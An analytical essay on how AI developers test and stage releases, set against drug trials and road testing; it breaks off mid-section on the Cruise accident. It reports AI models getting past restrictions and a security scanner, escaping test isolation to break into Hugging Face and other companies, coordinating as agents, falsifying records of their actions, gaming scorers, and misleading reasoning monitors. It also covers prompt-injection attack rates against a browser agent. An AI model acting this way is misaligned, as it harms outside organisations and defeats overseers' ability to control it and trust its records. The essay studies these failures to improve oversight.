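OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, learns from how people use it, and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards and the next system. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives as a reason that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The company cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a model, so it releases new systems to a gradually widening group and corrects problems as they appear. It also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that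 people can contribute more to decisions about AI once they have used it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do mental work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little from weak systems about the first dangerous one. They could practice for it only by treating current systems with more caution than those systems seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. Each would resemble the next, so the best way to make the next one safe would be to learn from the one already in use.

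If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. It also calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the old, excessive caution. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disputed this (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Brundage, who had worked on the release, said it was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that none of it assumed a sudden jump. OpenAI's posts from 2019 support him, since the company justified the delay in them by the risk of misuse and planned an evaluation after every stage. Brundage worried that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that the company would keep releasing models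 unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that the changes between OpenAI's future systems would be that small. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risk to humanity, objected that the public would encounter harmful behavior before the company had fully dealt with it.

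In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz agrees with releasing current models under proper precautions, but thinks the approach is good only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop". Outsiders can use this condition to judge a company by checking whether it ever stops because of what it discovers. He would also let developers be bolder with models they keep on their own servers, because they have more options if something goes wrong. People disagree more broadly about whether stopping and correcting would be enough with far more capable AI.

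### A model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a case in which the company did stop. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model then misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

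Earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then published the result. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been given. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and got through.

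OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, but in a long session, actions that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would never have approved. The model's evasion of the scanner was explicit in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, which made it easier to identify than it would be in a model that hid its intentions.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It reports that models which did better on these also behaved more safely in real use. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. The user then looks at what happened and decides whether the model may continue. This lets the user dismiss false alarms, but a hurried user can also let the model continue despite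 a real problem.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI is judging its own process here, and it gives outsiders few figures to check. It does not publish the number of replayed cases, the share that the monitor caught or the rate of false alarms. A replay also may not reproduce the original behavior, because the model's output varies and OpenAI could not rebuild every environment exactly. Rating severity by outcome can also make a near miss look harmless. In one "low-severity" miss, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command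 that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

The experience is good evidence that a developer should use a new model internally, under close monitoring, before offering it to anyone else. The company draws the broader conclusion that it supports iterative deployment. But the public had no access to this model, so the case does not show that a public release would have been a safe way to learn the same things.

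Even internal use had an effect that OpenAI could not reverse. It quickly closed the model's public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. The consequences were mild because the leaked material was a technique for training small language models. A more serious incident occurred that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

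### A browser agent, from pilot to general release

In August 2025 Anthropic offered a browser agent to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. The agent could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* explains that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of people's requests, the sites they visit and the malicious content on those sites. The main danger was prompt injection. In one test, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got the agent to delete the user's mail without asking.

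Before the pilot, Anthropic's red team tried 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7 percent to zero. These tests used a mode in which the agent acts without asking permission. By default, users had to approve risky actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked financial sites.

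Willison called 11.2 percent "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. He was surely right about a product open to everyone. It is better to find such failures in a trial with a small group of volunteers, particularly when the company warns them to avoid sensitive sites, as Anthropic did. But the people who write to those volunteers never agreed to take part, and a hijacked agent can expose their messages too.

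Anthropic opened the agent to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to every paid plan in 2026, each time after new tests.

| Access | Test | Without added safeguards | With the newest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Max users, August 2025 | 123 cases written by the red team | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| All Max users, November 2025 | Automated attacker, against Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| All paid plans, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional red teamers, against Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

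The rows use different tests, so the falling numbers don't measure progress directly. In November Anthropic warned that even a 1 percent success rate was a "meaningful risk", and a newer test showed that the warning was justified. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks in this test succeeded 16.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, compared with 1.4 percent in the earlier test. Anthropic had therefore widened access partly on the basis of a success rate that a better attacker could have raised about twelvefold.

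Anthropic retired its original evaluation because none of the attacks succeeded against three of its newer models, so the test could no longer show which of them was safer. On the replacement, with all safeguards on, attacks against Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. The successful attacks were all in scenarios that Anthropic rated low in severity.

It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside red teamers and monitoring of real use, but it does not report how many came from each source. The pilot may have revealed attacks that nobody inside the company had imagined, or the red team may have found most of them anyway.

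### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release could have helped criminals. Willison quotes Anthropic's April 7, 2026 announcement that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, through Project Glasswing. The organizations' main task was to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

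By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The difficulty was now checking, disclosing and fixing so many. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The restricted release therefore mainly gave defenders a head start, whereas Anthropic designed the browser pilot to find faults in its own product.

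In the same June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and called the model's safeguards strong enough. The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic had first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it admitted that Fable 5's were imprecise. For example, they passed most biology and chemistry questions, along with many harmless requests about security, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

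Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief trial. The export controls and the withdrawal came three days after the launch. The bounty's results are consistent with Amazon's later report, because Amazon's technique worked only on a narrow set of requests. But a bounty directs people toward the failures it pays for, and in this case a narrower bypass was enough to get the model withdrawn.

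When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, it opened a HackerOne program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. It also planned to have a team monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. After a general release, the speed of the response matters as much as the size of the reward, because an attacker may find the same flaw before anyone reads the report.

A developer can withdraw a model quickly when it runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user on the day of the order, and OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update in about a day. But law-abiding customers also lost access to Fable 5, for almost three weeks. The more people depend on a model, the more reluctant its developer will be to withdraw it over an uncertain warning.

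### What developers cannot undo or observe

Rollback works only while the developer controls every copy. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering it on hosted servers before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later, and estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The leak therefore left too little time for such research. Developers have to do most of their learning about a model before they publish its weights, and they have to protect the weights from theft even if they don't plan to publish them.

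Some harms also develop too slowly for a staged release to catch. In its 2022 report, OpenAI suspected that its models were already having significant effects on the labor market. It knew that some copywriters had become much more productive and that some jobs had been lost, but it did not understand the net effect well. Its internal studies of social impact often "raised more questions than answers". GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, so a rollback could prevent most of the harm. If a model gradually makes people dependent on it or weakens a profession, the evidence may appear only after several newer models have replaced it, when withdrawing the original would change little.

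Monitoring has blind spots because people can build monitors only for the problems they have in mind. OpenAI built its early tools to detect propaganda and had to extend them to spam. Its later controls checked single actions, but the danger came from long sequences of actions. Broader monitoring usually requires keeping more of what customers write. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic now requires all traffic, including business customers' traffic, to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises to use the data only for safety and to delete nearly all of it afterward. A patient attacker could still spread the work over several months, or divide it among several companies' models so that no company has the full record.

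## When the test itself causes harm

Finding failures in a test is safer than finding them in public only if the test harms nobody outside it. In 2026, models from four developers got into other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In the best-documented case, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

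OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said that, to estimate the most its models could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and run them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its products.

Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on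 Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the right flags by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

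The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note for other agents during a training run | |
| May 26 | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
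| June 26 | Some gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service | |
| June 27 | Their network activity set off an alert | OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Heavy activity crashed the service | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8 | They regained internet access and set up a new message board | |
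| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion that week |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing its source |
| July 19 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and then the public |
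| July 25 | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other services and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

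Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack material, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. OpenAI had removed this kind of safeguard from the attacking models.

OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later technical report shows that the July 19 alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore found its connection to the break-in while investigating something else, four days after Hugging Face had gone public. The Decoder noted that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's realization, which came 12 days after the agents returned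 to the internet on July 8. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, a day after describing the separate episode with its long-running model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### The June 27 warning

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in. Responders found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Suspicious network traffic is easier to dismiss during a hacking test, which may help explain the decision, but these agents were already acting outside their assigned tasks.

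OpenAI had another chance on July 5, when the crash led it to discover how much control the agents had gained over the service. It removed shared credentials, blocked the route it knew about, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had not changed what drove them to look for routes, including the impossible tasks and the very long time they had to work on them. The managers responsible for the July response did not know the significance of the messages between agents, although other employees had seen such messages in May and June.

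OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Outsiders have only the company's account of these decisions, because METR's investigation did not cover them. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

The investigators also found that the agents had studied how to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, though the two findings may concern different records. Either way, a developer that reads transcripts to find out what went wrong needs a copy that the agents cannot alter.

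OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more tightly, using separate layers of network controls so that one compromised service should not open a path to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

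The most relevant change for a case like June 27 is that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In June, the default was to continue the test unless responders had a reason to stop it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so this is weaker evidence of how well they would work in a different one.

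### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and reviewed 141,006 runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

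All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet by mistake. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
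| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation and continued |
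| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic calls the conduct misaligned and identifies two faults: "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing) and "recklessness" (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task).

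Experiments with Mythos 5 support the new judgment. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the signs of a real system were clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Testers usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognizes a test, but here the model did real harm while claiming that it was only a test.

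The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran that transcript.

Anthropic found no sign of concealment, coordination between agents or goals beyond the assigned exercise. The company has an incentive to play down its models' faults, so its harsher second assessment is more credible than its first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

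Anthropic's earlier safety checks gave no sign of misconduct this severe, and the first two affected organizations Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed anything. The January incident went undetected for about seven months. Other developers may have had similar incidents that neither they nor the victims have found. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

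### Why testers remove safeguards

If a model fails a hacking test with its safeguards on, the developer cannot tell whether the model couldn't do the task or the safeguards stopped it. This matters because someone may later jailbreak the model or steal it. To learn what such a person would gain, the developer has to test the model without some of its safeguards. But those safeguards would also have limited the damage if the model got out.

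OpenAI later measured how much protection it had given up. In preliminary experiments, running its models with the instructions and software used in its products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack, and a single agent started the main message board. How often isolated agents compromise infrastructure is therefore a poor guide to the danger when agents can share what they find.

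A developer can reduce the risk without spoiling the measurement. A classifier that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a hacking test, but a monitor can block only attacks on anything outside the test, which are not part of the ability being measured. OpenAI had monitors of this general kind for much of its other work but did not run them on these evaluations. Similarly, Anthropic thinks its models might never have gone onto the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

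Some conflict between safety and informativeness remains. Tasks that no model has solved can reveal a new ability, but some may be impossible, and benchmark builders cannot always tell which. Removing all the unsolved tasks would make the test safer but less informative. Realistic tests may also need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

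Both companies argue that better isolation and monitoring can make these tests safe enough. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is plausible, because the models used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's case is harder to explain as a simple mistake, because the company had tested its environment beforehand and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

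Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled those monitors too. A monitor that checks which systems an agent's actions actually reach would be harder to mislead in this way.

Without these tests, developers would not know what attackers could do with their models, and attackers might find out first. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon, so defenders need to know what to prepare for. But Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests. A developer can postpone a dangerous test until it has a safe place to run it, as OpenAI did when it disabled ExploitGym after the break-in.

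### Testing during training

The model mainly responsible for the break-in was never going to be released, so a pre-release test would not have examined it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned that such tests do little about model theft, misuse by employees, or harmful behavior during training and internal use.

Apollo Research, led by Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outside testing should therefore begin during training. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* proposes that outsiders test unfinished versions of a model, inspect the data and rewards used to train it, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo published it on July 5, 2026, six days before the break-in. A model might show a harmful tendency halfway through training and learn to hide it by the end. The assessments could run alongside training, so they need not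 delay a release.

After the incident, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Hobbhahn (2026) points out in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. As models do more of this work, they have more opportunities to cause harm before anyone outside the company can use them.

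OpenAI's records give a reason to look earlier. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behavior. OpenAI discovered these trends only when it reviewed the records after the break-in.

The incident is weaker evidence for Apollo's particular concern about models that hide their goals. These agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some refused to join because they considered it unethical, so reading their reasoning during training might have been enough to detect the problem. Apollo is very uncertain whether hidden goals are easier to detect during training. It also acknowledges that outsiders would need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and that nobody has established how to do these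 assessments well.

Testing earlier can also create new risks. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of an unreleased model, and running the same test on every unfinished version would have given agents more chances to escape. Inspecting training records doesn't carry this risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends continuous outside assessment of how companies monitor and restrict their internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for raising alarms.

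Those procedures matter because OpenAI's staff had already noticed the agents' activity in May and June. An outsider who saw the same signs could have warned senior managers, but someone with authority would still have had to stop the run. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control. If Apollo finds a problem during a run, OpenAI will still decide whether to stop the run.

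## How red teaming compares with drug trials, road tests and software beta tests

Long before AI developers did, other industries had to decide who can stop a dangerous test. In December 2024, Microsoft brought together outside experts on how risky products are tested in eight fields, including pharmaceuticals, aviation, nuclear energy and cybersecurity. Its June 2025 summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, reports that every field trades safety against efficiency and innovation, and that early choices about testing are hard to undo.

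The fields use tests for different purposes. Makers of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants must pass strict tests before their products can be sold or operated, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, people use tests more to learn about risks than to decide what a company may sell. Red teaming began as a way to find flaws, but developers and governments increasingly use it to help decide whether to release a model.

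| Practice | What is tried | Who bears the risk, and whether they agreed | What counts as failure | Who can stop it | What must be published | What happens after approval or launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | One drug, at set doses, for one disease | Volunteers who gave informed consent | Harm or lack of benefit, on measures chosen in advance | The company or the regulator | Results of most trials after Phase 1 | Further studies, reports of side effects, possible withdrawal |
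| Road test of a self-driving car | One driving system in a limited area | Passengers, who agreed, and other road users, who did not | Crashes, injuries and traffic violations | The company or the regulator | Crash reports | More crash reports, recalls, possible loss of the permit |
| Beta test | An unfinished program | Volunteers | Bugs and confusing features | The company; volunteers can quit | Usually nothing | Updates |
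| Gradual rollout | A finished update | A small share of users, who often don't know | Worse results than with the old version | The company, sometimes automatically | Usually nothing | Wider release or a rollback |
| Penetration test | A system's defenses | The owner, who gave permission | A successful break-in | The owner | Usually nothing | Repair and a retest |
| Red teaming of an AI model | A model's behavior under attack | The developer and testers, or outsiders if the test escapes | Whatever the developer or testers define as harmful | Usually only the developer | Few details; developers largely decide what a system card contains | Monitoring, new safeguards, and often a new model within months |

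### Drug trials

In the United States, a company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people. The application includes animal data and a protocol, the plan for the trial. As the FDA's *Step 3* explains, researchers decide beforehand who can take part, how many people they need, how long the trial will last, what dose to give and how to analyze the results. They also decide whether to have a control group, which gets a placebo or another treatment for comparison. A fixed plan makes it harder for a company to pick out a favorable result afterward and present it as the purpose of the trial.

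A red team needs more freedom, because it can't list in advance the failures it hopes to discover. But before seeing any findings, a developer can still write down which ones would delay a launch.

Phase 1 of a drug's trials involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers learn how much of the drug the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts several months to two years. It provides more safety data and helps researchers design Phase 3, but it is too small to show whether the drug helps. In Phase 3, researchers test whether it does on 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and they collect most of the safety data.

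According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3, so only 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led to a decision against release. The difference is partly because many drugs fail in trials for not working, whereas red teams don't test whether a model is useful.

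During a large trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug. The company may therefore set up a data monitoring committee that can see each group's results as they accumulate. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the FDA, says the committee should be independent of the company. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. US rules require one only for certain emergency research done without every patient's consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious harm.

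The outside evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar role, since they see private results but can't stop a release. However, a drug company that ignored its committee would still need the FDA's permission to sell the drug. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls the FDA a "veto player" on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Companies run the trials themselves, and he thinks they would run fewer randomized ones if the FDA couldn't keep a drug off the market.

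The case study by Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes drug approval as a system in which companies must run a minimum set of experiments and the state may veto the drug. Companies can't earn money from a new drug without authorization, so they pay for the experiments. Most AI developers can earn money from a model without passing any outside test, so they have less reason to pay for a test that may go badly, like the developer in the economic model who skips a beta test that society would want.

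The FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, an early measure used in place of the result people care about, such as tumor shrinkage instead of longer survival. Carpenter is open to wider use of surrogates but thinks it requires follow-up after approval. An attack success rate is also a surrogate, because a low rate matters only if it means less harm. Surrogates can mislead. For several changes in ChatGPT's behavior, the results on OpenAI's difficult prompts showed the wrong direction of change.

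### What the Vioxx trials missed

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) passed the FDA's tests and went on sale in May 1999. More than 80 million people took it before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* reports that about 4 percent of new drugs leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials missed.

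The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The FDA received its results in June 2000. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on Vioxx and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the researchers could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart.

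The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevents growths in the colon. Over about two and a half years, 19 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had non-fatal heart attacks, compared with 6 of 1,299 on placebo. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, the increased risk appeared after 18 months of treatment.

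A Phase 3 trial that treated each patient for six months could easily have missed this. Suppose it had 3,000 patients, half on Vioxx and half on a placebo, and they had heart attacks at the average rates in APPROVe. The placebo group would have one or two heart attacks and the Vioxx group four or five, a difference that could well be due to chance. In an actual six-month trial, the difference would probably be smaller still, because the risk took longer than that to appear.

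Reports from doctors were also unlikely to reveal the problem. *Early Identification* estimates that such reporting misses more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions and is poor at detecting events that are already common. If a 65-year-old has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The FDA guidance points out that a single case of some rare conditions, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, can implicate a drug. To link a drug to heart attacks in older people, researchers have to compare groups.

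A red team that gets one usable set of weapon instructions from a model has shown that a safeguard failed. But if a chatbot made its users slightly lonelier, each case would look like ordinary loneliness. To detect the effect, researchers would need a comparison group and plenty of time, and a red-team campaign usually has neither. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teaming to identify failures and field tests to learn how often they occur in regular use.

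Nobody knows exactly how much harm Vioxx did. *Early Identification* applies APPROVe's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users, which gives a potential 1.3 million extra cases worldwide. This is probably too high, since many users must have taken the drug for much less time than the trial's patients. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 percent while Vioxx was on sale, closely following prescriptions for Vioxx and a similar drug. Stays for three unrelated conditions did not follow this pattern, which makes the link more credible, although other causes could still have contributed.

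The FDA was also slow to act on the evidence it had. The drug's label carried no warning about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002, almost two years after the agency received the VIGOR results. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the FDA to request more safety trials, but it required only precautions on the label. Even a regulator that can block a product can receive a warning and do too little, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

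In the final episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, says that drug regulation emphasizes tests before approval so heavily that required follow-up studies do not always happen. Regulators have limited resources, and companies have less incentive to run a study once they can sell the drug.

### Miles on the road

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse requires

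3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the cars' actual death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same test requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before offering the cars to the public.

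Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has gathered much of its safety evidence by carrying passengers, gradually adding cities. A peer-reviewed study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. In February 2026 the company put its total at nearly 200 million driverless miles.

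That is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but weaker evidence about deaths. The total was still below Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, and the record was no longer free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, killing one person. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but a comparison with all human driving must also cover it, because the human figures include deaths regardless of fault.

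Self-driving cars can also be safer than human drivers overall and still be a particular danger in some situations, such as when children are getting off a school bus. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses, including after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo recalled its software that December. Developers therefore need to test specific situations as well as many miles of ordinary driving.

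### The Cruise accident

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

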